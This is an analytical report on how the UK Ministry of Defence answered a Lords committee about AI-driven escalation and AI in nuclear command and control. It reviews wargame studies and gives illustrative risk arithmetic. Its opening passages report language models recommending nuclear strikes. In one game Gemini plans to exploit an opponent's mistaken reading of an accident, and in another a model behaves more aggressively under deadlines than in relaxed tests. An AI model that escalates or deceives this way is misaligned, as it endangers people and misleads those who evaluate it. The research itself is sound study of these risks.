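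Payne reported tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Threats seldom worked, with the opponent de-escalating after only a quarter of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession.

The 95 per cent figure may be slightly too high. Payne counted every action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, and the higher levels include a strategic threat, which a model can make without firing a weapon. Some games may therefore have been counted even though no nuclear weapon was used. His paper quotes many choices of actual nuclear strikes, so correcting for this would not change the finding much.

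The results most relevant to speed come from the 12 games with a deadline. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained, crossed the tactical nuclear level 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games. However, the deadline limited the number of turns, not how long the model could think. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the two effects. Even so, the finding suggests that a system tested under relaxed conditions may appear safer than it is.

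Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. They twice took GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war when it had chosen a lower level. In one case it had described its plan as "strictly limited to military targets". Ovink had worried that opponents would mistake accidents for attacks, and in these games some models preferred to leave that mistake uncorrected and tried to benefit from it. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent would now think it more reckless than it was, and planned to use that reputation to keep the territory it had gained.

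*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that found less escalation. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and put multiple-choice questions about them to versions of eight models: Claude, DeepSeek, ERNIE, Gemini, GLM, GPT, Llama and Qwen. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

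The gap between 2 per cent and 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. His games contained about 31 choices each across both players. If every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it at least once, so even a fairly cautious adviser could recommend it at some point in a long crisis. Reaching 95 per cent would take a chance of about 9 per cent per choice. The calculation is rough, since one side's choices affect the other's, but it suggests that repetition accounts for a good part of the difference and the design of Payne's game for much of the rest.

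Jensen and colleagues found the models inconsistent as well. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so their data cannot show whether experts would have been more consistent or more cautious.

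The language of the question can also affect what a model recommends. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of a worsening crisis and asked them to choose only the tenth move. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Other researchers think that users can control much of this behaviour. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, adapted a 2024 wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested had been prone to sudden escalation. They ran the game ten times at each setting with a small model, Mistral-7B. Prompting the model to reason about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and reducing the randomness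 of its answers cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security were premature.

Their results do not fully support that conclusion. They tested one model in one scenario, and even with the best instructions it still escalated somewhat over the 14 simulated days. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. That omission matters because a government at war may not want to tell its software to look for ways to back down, particularly if it expects the enemy not to do the same.

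League and Dawson (2026) challenge Payne most directly in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players avoided war, and did so again after the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then gave Red an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that the escalation in earlier studies may have come from the goals written into the games rather than from the models.

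Payne's own paper offers some support for this. The instructions to a player in one of his scenarios included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited it when explaining why it had to press its advantage. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they also let players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they do not know which difference mattered. They have proposed an experiment to separate the two, which would need only a few hundred runs of a single model.

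These experiments are evidence about AI that advises a headquarters or a government, not about weapons that fire within seconds. The danger with an AI adviser is that busy people will accept bad advice. If League and Dawson are right, a defence ministry has more control over that danger than Payne's results suggest, because it writes the objectives for its own software. It would still have to guess what objectives its opponents had written for theirs.

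## The recommendation on escalation by autonomous weapons and the ministry's answer

The Committee made two recommendations about escalation. The broader one is conclusion 18, in paragraph 149 of its report. The Committee accepted that AI, including autonomous weapons, could bring Britain and its allies "significant strategic benefits", such as stronger conventional deterrence, but said that the government must not use autonomous weapons "in a way that could result in unintended increases in escalatory risk". The ministry never said whether it agreed. It answered conclusion 18 together with two conclusions about terrorists and other armed groups, and half of the joint answer describes what the Home Office and the police are doing to counter drones.

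### How both halves can be true

The warning reflects what most witnesses had told the Committee about speed, uncertainty and mistaken signals. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told* reports that experts at the first evidence session also worried that AI weapons could make violence more frequent, because governments would find it much easier to resort to force.

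A weapon's speed can increase both deterrence and the risk of escalation. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, explain that forces able to respond quickly and effectively make a threat of retaliation more credible, which may discourage an attack. In a crisis, though, the same speed leaves leaders less time to decide. One side may also strike first because it believes, even wrongly, that AI has given attackers the advantage.

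Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of attacking a British outpost in any year, and that one attack in ten would grow into a major war. The yearly risk of a major war is then 0.5 per cent. Britain installs autonomous weapons, and the chance of an attack falls to 3 per cent. But fighting now moves faster, and one attack in five grows into a major war, so the yearly risk of a major war rises to 0.6 per cent even though deterrence has improved. The weapons would have reduced that risk only if fewer than one attack in six had grown into a major war.

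To answer the Committee's warning, a ministry therefore has to consider what happens when deterrence fails, not just show that a weapon deters.

### What the Committee asked for

The Committee's recommendation gives no criteria for judging this. Keith Dear had told the April 2023 session that AI systems would come to guard other AI systems against escalation. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Lord Lisvane replied that this immediately raised the question of where to set the "speed bumps" and by what criteria.

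Taken literally, the recommendation is also far too strict. Almost any armed patrol "could" lead to an unwanted clash, so Britain would have to keep its autonomous weapons away from every rival's forces. It might even have to stop using Phalanx, the naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The Committee can hardly have meant this, having just described the benefits of such weapons. A more sensible reading is that commanders should not use an autonomous weapon where it would be more likely than a crewed one to start or widen a conflict by mistake. Somebody would have to make that comparison before deploying the weapon.

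The word "unintended" leaves the government free to escalate deliberately. This is consistent with Sir Lawrence Freedman's evidence that Ukraine had stayed in the war by escalating deliberately.

The recommendation covers only weapons, although several witnesses had worried about AI that gives advice or analyses intelligence. In the April 2024 debate, a member of the Committee explained that, with limited time to report, "we confined our conversations to lethal weapon systems" (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The same member still asked whether faster analysis would fuel escalation.

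### The chapter on safeguards

The ministry's answer is in the third section of the response, "Safeguarding against risks", which addresses six of the Committee's conclusions in nine paragraphs.

In conclusion 3, the Committee commended the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety agreed by governments at a British summit in November 2023, and encouraged the UK Ministry of Defence to apply its principles to defence. The ministry replied that these principles were already "well aligned" with its own, and that it would "examine options" for applying them more explicitly when it next revised its AI policy. It also promised to keep working with the new AI Safety Institute on threats from the most advanced AI models. This counts as accepted in part, because the ministry agreed with the aim but did not commit to applying the principles more explicitly.

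Conclusion 15 relates more closely to escalation. The Committee thought too little was being done to protect British systems from interference or to counter enemy autonomous weapons. It warned against a "sole-ownership fallacy", the mistake of planning as if only one's own side will have such weapons. An enemy who could interfere with a British weapon might make it fire when no British commander wanted it to, so better protection would also prevent some accidental escalation.

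The ministry pointed to its 2022 strategy and said that "significant work" on threats, resilience and countermeasures was under way, but it gave no examples. The answer is graded as a restatement of existing policy, though its brevity is easy to defend because a list of weaknesses in British systems would help an enemy.

### Three conclusions in one box

The response reprints the Committee's conclusions in boxes, with an answer after each box. Conclusion 18 shares its box with conclusions 16 and 17. Conclusion 16 is that cheap commercial drones and widely available AI software could let armed groups build autonomous weapons. In conclusion 17, the Committee asked the government to show Parliament that it was committed to "deterrence by denial" against such groups, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. The Committee also wanted methods to limit the spread of the technologies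 these groups could use to build the weapons.

These two conclusions are about weapons that others might use against Britain, while conclusion 18 is about weapons that Britain might use. The Committee's report kept the subjects apart, placing conclusion 18 fourteen paragraphs after conclusion 17. Conclusion 18 would have fitted better with conclusion 19, on nuclear command, where the Committee again referred to "enhanced escalatory risk", but the ministry answered conclusion 19 separately.

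The table shows how the ministry divided its answer to the three.

| Paragraph | Approximate words | Subject | Conclusion it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 50 | Opportunities and threats from AI | 16 |
| 40 | 115 | Work across government, including research on escalation; export controls | 17, and briefly 18 |
| 41 | 75 | Duties of the Home Office Counter-Drones Unit | 17 |
| 42 | 85 | The unit's work with police forces | 17 |

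In paragraph 39, the ministry recognised that AI presented both opportunities and "significant strategic challenges". Its examples were adversaries and armed groups who might use AI for cyber-attacks and misinformation. It also mentioned new challenges from "misuse or misadventure". It did not say whose misadventure it meant, but the word could include an accident with a British weapon, and this is the closest the ministry came in the four paragraphs to admitting that such an accident was possible.

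In paragraph 40, the ministry first cited "significant work" across government to follow the technology, understand the worst risks and reduce them. One of its three examples was cooperation with civil society and technology companies on safeguards and regulation, which has little to do with how the armed forces use weapons. Another was action with international partners on "potentially destabilising effects". That might well include talks about escalation, but the ministry named no country, forum or proposal.

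The remaining example was "research and expert consultations" on "potential risks of miscommunication and inadvertent military escalation at times of tension". This is the only explicit mention of escalation in the answer, and it is narrower than the Committee's warning. "At times of tension" suggests a crisis before fighting starts, whereas the Committee's wording would also cover a limited war that grows into a larger one. The ministry also undertook only to understand the risk, which does not by itself prevent a government from sending an autonomous weapon somewhere it should not go.

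The ministry ends the paragraph by saying it would, where appropriate, use existing arms control treaties and export controls to limit the spread of sensitive technology and to deter states from deliberately passing it to armed groups. These measures may help against advanced military equipment, but they do much less about the danger in conclusion 16, because a group that buys commercial drones and downloads free software does not need a foreign government to supply it.

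Paragraphs 41 and 42, the most specific part of the answer, describe the Counter-Drones Unit, which leads the government's work on drone security within Britain. The unit has helped police forces detect, track and identify drones, and can draw on forensic and investigative skills after an incident. This is a fair reply to the request for deterrence by denial, although the ministry described existing work and did not mention autonomous drones. Autonomy could matter to the police, because a drone that finds its own target may have no radio link to jam. Conclusion 17 therefore receives the grade "existing policy restated".

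The Counter-Drones Unit is also the only body in the four paragraphs with a stated responsibility, and it is part of another department. The ministry did not commit to restraining its own use of autonomous weapons. It did not describe a test for deciding when the risk of escalation was too high, name an official to apply one, or set a date.

The ministry did not make clear whether it accepted the principle in conclusion 18. It could have given a short, direct answer, for example by promising that by the end of 2024 it would have a procedure requiring a senior officer to compare an autonomous weapon with a crewed alternative before sending the weapon anywhere it might meet the forces of a nuclear-armed state. It could also have refused, as it plainly did when the Committee asked for an official definition of autonomous weapons.

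### What came of the research

Two publications show some of what the government has since funded. The ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office jointly commissioned the larger one, a study by Black and colleagues, in March 2024, the month after the government's response. The study therefore cannot be the research that the ministry had described as already under way, though it may have grown out of that research. James Black, the study's first author, had given evidence to the Committee the year before.

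It was a one-month scoping study. RAND says the team reviewed about 200 sources, chosen from a longlist of 1,500, and interviewed more than 50 people from governments, the United Nations, NATO, industry, universities and campaign groups. RAND published the results on 6 September 2024, and the government put them on its website on 8 October.

Black and colleagues put escalation among ten priority issues for governments. They did not estimate how likely each issue was, because they thought the evidence too uncertain. They added some detail to what the Committee had heard. A state that attacked a pipeline with a drone, for example, might blame a software fault, and the victim would have to decide how to respond without knowing whether this was true. Governments in a crisis often slow military movements to give diplomats time, and AI-driven operations could make this harder. Leaders might also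 take risks because they overestimated new weapons that nobody had tested properly.

Their main remedy was for Britain to develop transparency and confidence-building measures with allies and with competitors such as China. One model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their navies should behave towards each other and ways to report incidents and share information. This is more concrete than anything in paragraph 40. A similar agreement on uncrewed vessels might reduce the chance that one government would treat a malfunction in another's vessel as an attack.

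However, the study does not fill the gap in the ministry's answer. The government had asked about strategic effects, and the team left out tactical and operational consequences except where they might add up to strategic ones. A British commander could not learn from the study when an autonomous weapon would be too risky to use. The further work that Black and colleagues promised was meant to inform Britain's "strategy for international engagement", which again means diplomacy. They also advised the ministry to adopt AI faster while making itself more resilient to hostile or accidental misuse. That advice can be consistent with avoiding escalation only if someone checks the effect of each new weapon.

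The other publication is a policy note by James Johnson, the Aberdeen lecturer who had asked the Committee in June 2023 for government research on inadvertent escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) covers AI's effects on escalation and deterrence. Johnson wrote it for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government had set up. The British Foreign Office funded the series it belongs to, but the experts who wrote for it chose their topics freely. The note is evidence that the British government supported research in this area, but not that the ministry had examined its own weapons.

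The ministry may also have done secret research. If so, it could still have stated in a public summary which questions it had studied and whether any rules had changed as a result.

### Secrecy and loose wording

The ministry has a reasonable defence. It acknowledged the risk of inadvertent escalation and then commissioned a study in which that risk was a major subject. The Committee had also made a precise reply difficult by wording conclusion 18 so that nobody could follow it literally. It asked for restraint but not for a procedure, a report or a deadline, so the ministry did not overlook any specific task.

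The ministry may have seen little need for a new promise because it felt it was already doing what the Committee wanted. Computer Weekly reports the government's view that the call to proceed with caution "mirrors the MoD's approach to AI adoption". But officials did not write that the ministry agreed with conclusion 18 and already followed it, though they could have.

The need for secrecy is a stronger defence of the ministry's answer. Any limits on autonomous weapons would probably appear in rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. If an enemy knew that a British vessel would always wait a minute before firing back, it could plan an attack around that minute. The UK Ministry of Defence gave the Committee private briefings during the inquiry, so members may have heard more than the response contains. The ministry also promised to share suitable information with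 Parliament through "appropriate mechanisms" where national security prevented publication.

But if a limit is secret, opponents do not know about it, so it cannot ease the pressure to fire first that Kenneth Payne had described. The ministry could have confirmed that it assessed the risk of escalation without revealing what its limits were. In the next paragraph of the response, it repeated a public pledge about human control of nuclear weapons, even though they are far more secret than patrol boats.

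Lord Houghton suggested another defence in the April House of Lords debate when he said, in a personal capacity, that some expert witnesses had turned "what is ultimately a practical problem of battlefield management" into an enormously complicated ethical challenge. If he is right, commanders can deal with escalation by autonomous weapons as they do with other weapons, through orders and the chain of command. The ministry relied on this idea elsewhere in its response, when describing human involvement and accountability, but did not apply it to escalation.

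The ministry may have kept to general statements to avoid a commitment, though it did not give this reason. When it rejected the Committee's definitions, it said that its priority was to "maximise our military capability" and that Britain must keep its "freedom of action" against less responsible adversaries. A public rule about escalation could have restricted that freedom, especially if opponents or campaigners later cited it against a British deployment.

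Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* thought the response as a whole merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. That is a fair complaint about several of the answers, but on escalation the ministry did not make clear what its course was.

The ministry's response to conclusion 18 gets the grade "a different question answered". The phrase about research would, by itself, count as "existing policy restated", since it describes work that the ministry said it was already doing. The rest of the response is about what others might do to Britain. The recommendation's loose wording excuses the lack of a detailed test, and secrecy may excuse the lack of published limits. But the ministry could still have said whether it accepted that its own autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation.

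## The recommendation to ban AI in nuclear command and the ministry's answer

In its other recommendation about escalation (conclusion 19, in paragraph 161 of its report), the Committee recommended that Britain take the lead in seeking an international ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Ministry of Defence replied in paragraph 43 of the government's response that it would maintain human political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

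The Committee and the ministry both ruled out letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own. The Committee also wanted to keep AI out of the work leading up to a launch decision, but the ministry left itself free to use it there.

### Where AI could enter, and what could go wrong

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists five jobs that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, adds that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. The table shows six places where AI could enter such a network.

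| Point of entry | What AI might do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Pick out a missile launch in satellite and radar data | It misreads an unfamiliar signal, or an enemy feeds it false data |
| Intelligence analysis | Compare images, intercepts and reports for signs of an attack | Analysts take a pattern that often precedes an attack as proof of one |
| Planning | Propose targets and work out which forces are ready | A mistake in the data removes an option that leaders should have seen |
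| Advice to leaders | Summarise the crisis and compare possible responses | A leader with little time trusts a confident recommendation |
| Communications | Find intruders in the network and route messages around damage | It blocks a genuine order, or a hacker gains control of it |
| Launch | Fire without a human decision | An error at any earlier point leads straight to a nuclear strike |

The evidence is mixed on how far nuclear states have already integrated AI into their command systems. James Johnson, a lecturer at Aberdeen, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in 2023 that Russia and China seemed, from open sources, to be doing so rapidly. Two years later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain.

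According to UK Parliament's summary of the report, the Committee reasoned that AI could make NC3 more effective, but could also encourage arms races, leave less time for decisions and make nuclear use more likely in a crisis. Someone could also hack the AI tool or compromise its training data, and people could treat its outputs as facts when they are only statistical correlations.

Time matters most for early warning and advice. Johnson said an American president would have around 30 minutes to respond to a Russian missile launched from land, and as little as 15 if it came from a submarine. An AI tool that confirmed or dismissed an alarm sooner could give the president more of those minutes to think. But the armed forces might use the time saved to respond faster. SIPRI (2025) warns that AI tools for military decisions could push leaders to react faster, and so make mistakes more likely,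 even when the tools have no nuclear role.

Training data is a particular problem for early warning because there is no record of the large nuclear attack that such a system exists to detect, so engineers have to rely on tests and simulations. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 commentary from a research school in Singapore, notes that a system may do well in simulations and still struggle in real use. An enemy who tampered with the data might also teach the system to ignore certain threats, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis. A missed attack poses a different danger from a false alarm, since a state that doubted its own warning system might feel it had to keep its forces ready to fire at short notice.

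Made-up figures can show why it is dangerous to read a correlation as a fact. Imagine a warning system that detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. If the chance of an attack in a severe crisis is also one in 1,000 each day, then over a million such days the system would detect 990 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so an alarm would be right only about half the time. On quiet days, with a one-in-a-million chance of attack, about one alarm in 1,000 would be right. A prime minister told that the system was "99 per cent accurate" could easily mistake that figure for the chance that missiles were on their way.

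A second system with the same record would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first system's. In the crisis example, an alarm from both at once would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if the same AI model processed the data from both sensors, one flaw could cause both alarms, and their agreement would mean very little. Shanahan worries that such errors could spread through connected systems while people under stress trust the machines too much.

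### King and Johnson before the Committee

Johnson gave his evidence on 15 June 2023 alongside Christopher King, who headed the weapons of mass destruction branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. King opposed any use of AI to launch nuclear weapons on authority leaders had given in advance. He accepted that some thought such a "dead hand" might strengthen deterrence for a time, but said it would make accidental or mistaken nuclear use more likely. He said there were legal, ethical and political arguments for human control, but that "the avoidance of extinction" was perhaps the simplest.

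King thought that the people deciding whether to launch needed accurate information and as much time as possible, as well as control over the launch itself. He was equally worried that AI could be used to attack NC3. An attacker might use AI to hack an early-warning system, or to feed the system convincing fabricated data (deepfakes), so that a state believed a nuclear strike was under way. The attacker might be a third party who wanted two nuclear powers to fight, or even a sophisticated armed group. Interference with NC3 could also create what King called "use it or lose it" situations, in which leaders fire because they fear they will soon be unable to.

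A state could remove every AI model from its own nuclear command and still receive false data that an enemy's AI had produced. King therefore thought an agreement would be more valuable if it also prohibited interference with NC3.

Johnson applied the Committee's earlier evidence on machine speed to nuclear crises, where he thought AI-enabled weapons would leave less room to deliberate or back down. He also thought the thresholds on the way to nuclear war were unclear and "very much in the eye of the beholder". One example would be bombing a radar that also warns of nuclear attack.

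He suggested that states could require human supervision of AI in NC3, decide in advance who is responsible for errors, and add backups and fail-safes. He also mentioned "graceful degradation", the hope that an AI system will keep working reasonably well in unfamiliar situations, but called the idea "Pollyanna-ish". He proposed prohibiting only autonomous launch and attacks on NC3 or the satellites that support it.

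Both witnesses expected a ban to be hard to verify. King said there were justified concerns that nobody could check or enforce an agreement on AI in NC3. Johnson gave some of the reasons by comparing AI with nuclear material. Inspectors can monitor uranium and plutonium, though with difficulty, because they are physical substances. AI is mostly software, it keeps changing, and private companies that also sell it for civilian use produce much of it. An inspector may be able to see a machine's sensors but not its algorithm, and a small change to the software may turn an ordinary weapon into a smart one. Johnson made that last point about autonomous weapons, but it applies even more strongly to a nuclear command centre, which no state would readily let a rival inspect.

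King nevertheless thought the nuclear-armed states should try to negotiate. Even a non-binding agreement could reduce risk and build confidence if all of them joined, though he was not optimistic that this would happen soon.

The Bishop of Coventry asked about a bill in the US Congress to stop federal money being used for an automated nuclear launch without meaningful human control. Johnson described its critics' arguments and found one "quite persuasive": if America gave up AI in its nuclear systems by law, Russia and China would have less reason to negotiate about theirs. This objection to acting alone does not count against the Committee's recommendation to seek an international prohibition, which did not require Britain to go first.

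At the end of the session, each witness made one recommendation to Britain. King wanted the government to work with other nuclear-armed states on practical ways to reduce risk, including human control over launch, and to explain the issue to all members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Johnson wanted the practical guidance and research that he had found missing from the 2022 strategy. In asking for guidance on using AI in NC3, he assumed that Britain might use it there. Neither witness asked for a ban on all AI in NC3, so the Committee's recommendation went further than either of theirs.

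Johnson also referred to Britain's "AI-free nuclear pledge". The government has promised only that politicians will keep control, which does not rule out AI. If a specialist can describe the pledge this way, other people may well believe that Britain has already promised what the Committee was asking for.

### One false alarm under a pledge and under a ban

During a crisis, an AI model that interprets satellite data for a British warning centre could mistake sunlight reflecting off high cloud for rocket exhaust and report five missiles with high confidence. If an officer passed the report on, the Prime Minister, who alone can authorise a nuclear strike, would have to decide what to do.

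The pledge permits all of this. Even if the Prime Minister believed the report and ordered a nuclear strike, the government would have kept its promise, because a political leader would have made the decision. The Committee's ban would have kept the model out of the warning centre.

However, false warnings could still occur under a ban. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system, which had no modern AI, registered reflected sunlight as American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alert as false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. In the April 2024 debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Stevens of Birmingham said that anyone who doubted the need for human control should look up Petrov.

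Petrov's case is a good argument for human control, but not for the political control described in paragraph 43, because he was not a political leader. His job was to assess the warning before it reached one. A government could replace an officer like him with an AI model and still say truthfully that it had maintained human *political* control. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States had promised, in broader wording that Shanahan quotes, human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That wording would seem to cover Petrov's job, but the ministry did not repeat it in its answer to the Committee.

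AI might also have improved the warning. In the same debate, the Earl of Erroll recalled an incident in which faulty sensors seemed to show an attack on the United States until somebody had doubts. He thought an AI system might have noticed the problem sooner, but added that "it might have done the opposite". If AI reduced false alarms in the earlier example from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the share of alarms during the crisis that were correct would rise from half to about 91 per cent. A ban would rule out that improvement. But nobody can test a warning system against a real nuclear attack, so it would be hard to know whether a new model had achieved it.

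Britain is also less exposed to this kind of mistake than some other nuclear powers. It always has a nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, which should survive a surprise attack, so a prime minister who doubted a warning could wait to see whether the attack was real. A country that relies more on missiles in fixed silos may feel greater pressure to fire them before they are destroyed. The ministry was encouraging such countries to copy its pledge about who makes the decision, but the pledge would protect them less because their decision depends so heavily on the warning.

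### A broad ban or a narrow pledge

Conclusion 19 does not define AI or make any exceptions, so the Committee's wording would prohibit many uses of AI that have little to do with escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) mentions predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when equipment will fail, as one useful application. If the equipment is a radio that carries nuclear orders, this counts as AI in NC3 and would be banned. The ban would also cover AI software that protects the network against hackers, which Lord Lisvane himself had listed among AI's benefits. Removing that software could increase one of the dangers that led the Committee to ask for a ban.

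In another respect, the ban would be too narrow, because leaders in a nuclear crisis would also use information from ordinary intelligence systems that nobody counts as part of NC3. Shanahan warns that they may not know AI has shaped this information. If the satellite in the example had belonged to a conventional intelligence unit, a ban limited to NC3 might not have applied to its software, but the Prime Minister would have received the same false report.

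The Committee may not have wanted everything its wording implies. On the day the report came out, Salerno-Garthwaite (2023), in *Lords*, quoted Lord Lisvane as saying that intelligence gathered with AI "may feed into political and military decisions". The Committee found "consigning decisions to artificial intelligence in the nuclear sphere" unacceptable. This is quite close to the government's pledge, although Lord Lisvane may have been predicting the use of AI in intelligence rather than approving it. By April 2024 he was taking the broader view. He complained to the House that the government did "not commit to removing AI entirely" from NC3, and said it should at least lead efforts to prohibit it.

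The best argument for the broad version is that nobody would have to decide which AI models were safe enough for nuclear warning. Officials might get that decision wrong, and they would probably be under pressure to approve whatever a rival was already using. A simple rule would also make it harder for a state to add AI gradually, in steps that each seem harmless. The rule would be difficult to verify, but so is the pledge, because no foreign government can tell whether a prime minister would question a machine's advice or just approve it.

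The pledge would require other nuclear states to give up very little. This is its main advantage, because they might accept it, but also its main weakness. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. If this is right, the pledge prevents something that was already unlikely and does not reduce the greater danger.

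Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives some reason to worry less about the people who receive the machine's advice, because they may become less inclined to trust AI too much as they gain experience with it. This seems plausible for officers who use a system every day and see its mistakes, but less so for a prime minister, who may encounter it only in occasional exercises before having to rely on it in a crisis.

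Some options lay between a ban and a pledge. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a European Leadership Network report, calls on nuclear-armed states to agree a moratorium on integrating "high-risk" AI models. Such a moratorium could exempt maintenance software. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes regular reports on AI tools in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Shanahan wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. A president could then at least ask how reliable the assessment was.

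Britain could also have made a more precise promise of its own, for example that it would never treat a warning as confirmed based on AI alone, and that a trained person would check the original sensor data. This would have dealt with the false alarm in the example without banning anything or revealing how the warning system worked.

Britain later voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that was much weaker than a ban. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) demands human control and oversight of NC3, including systems that contain AI. According to RSIS, Britain, France and the United States said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. Labour was in office by then, so the vote does not prove what Conservative ministers thought in February 2024, but it does suggest that the words "regardless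 of any use of AI" were more than a formality.

### What paragraph 43 leaves unanswered

In paragraph 43, the UK Ministry of Defence repeated the pledge from the 2022 strategy and said Britain was "actively encouraging" other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. It described Britain as "at the forefront" of international work to reduce nuclear risk and promised to keep taking part in talks about "crucial AI-related strategic risks". It did not name those risks or say where the talks would take place.

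The ministry did not mention a prohibition in the paragraph. It also did not discuss the Committee's reasons for wanting one, which were hacking, training data and the time available for decisions. Elsewhere in the same document, by contrast, it openly refused a request about the definition of autonomous weapons.

The ministry could easily have defended a refusal by saying that a ban would be too broad and impossible to verify. King and Johnson had both told the Committee how hard it would be to check such an agreement. The ministry may have preferred not to refuse openly because doing so might have made Britain look less committed to reducing nuclear risk just as it was asking other states to match its pledge.

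Lord Lisvane did not get a direct answer in the April debate either. He had asked for a ban on AI throughout NC3, which includes systems that cannot fire weapons. The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who replied for the government, instead addressed the "very serious issue of autonomous nuclear weapons" and called on other nuclear states to match Britain's commitment.

As a reply to conclusion 19, paragraph 43 gets the grade "a different question answered", because the Committee asked whether AI should have any place in nuclear command and the ministry said who would make the final decision. "Accepted in part" is arguable, since the ministry shared the aim of keeping nuclear decisions in human hands and was already seeking international support for it, but it did not commit to any part of the prohibition on AI in NC3 that the Committee had asked for. "Rejected" would describe the practical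 result, but the ministry never said that it disagreed. The pledge taken alone is "existing policy restated".

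## Britain's pledge of human political control over nuclear weapons

The nuclear pledge that the ministry gave the Committee in February 2024 repeated wording the UK government had first published in the Defence AI Strategy of June 2022. Six weeks after publishing the strategy, Britain joined France and the United States in the second, broader promise that the ministry left out of its reply.

### Two promises in one summer

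Britain, France and the United States made the second promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (these three, Russia and China) and obliges them to pursue disarmament. The table compares the strategy with the 2022 paper.

| | Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 | NPT working paper, July 2022 |
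|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Britain | Britain, France and the United States |
| Mention of AI | "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems" | None |
| What they will maintain | "human political control" | "human control and involvement" |
| What it applies to | "our nuclear weapons" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| When | "at all times" | No time stated |
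| Other states | Britain "strongly" encourages a similar commitment | The three offer to work with others on measures the conference could endorse |

The word "political" makes the British promise stricter than the joint one in one way, because a government that gave a general the power to order a launch would break the British promise but might still keep the joint one. The joint promise is broader in most other respects. "Informing" covers the people who interpret a warning before a prime minister hears of it, and "executing" covers those who transmit and carry out an order.

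The weak point of the joint promise is that the three governments did not say which actions are "critical", or how much a person must do to be involved in one. An analyst who spent ten seconds on a machine's assessment before forwarding it might satisfy the wording. The governments also did not mention AI in the paper, so the promise covers AI only because it covers all critical actions, whatever technology is used.

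In the same paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to keeping procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. The ministry could have cited this commitment in response to the Committee's concern about decision time, but did not.

Between 2022 and 2025, ministers and officials generally used the narrower wording when they wrote or spoke for Britain alone, and the wider wording in texts they agreed with other governments. The difference may only reflect who drafted the texts, but it meant that Parliament kept hearing the narrower pledge.

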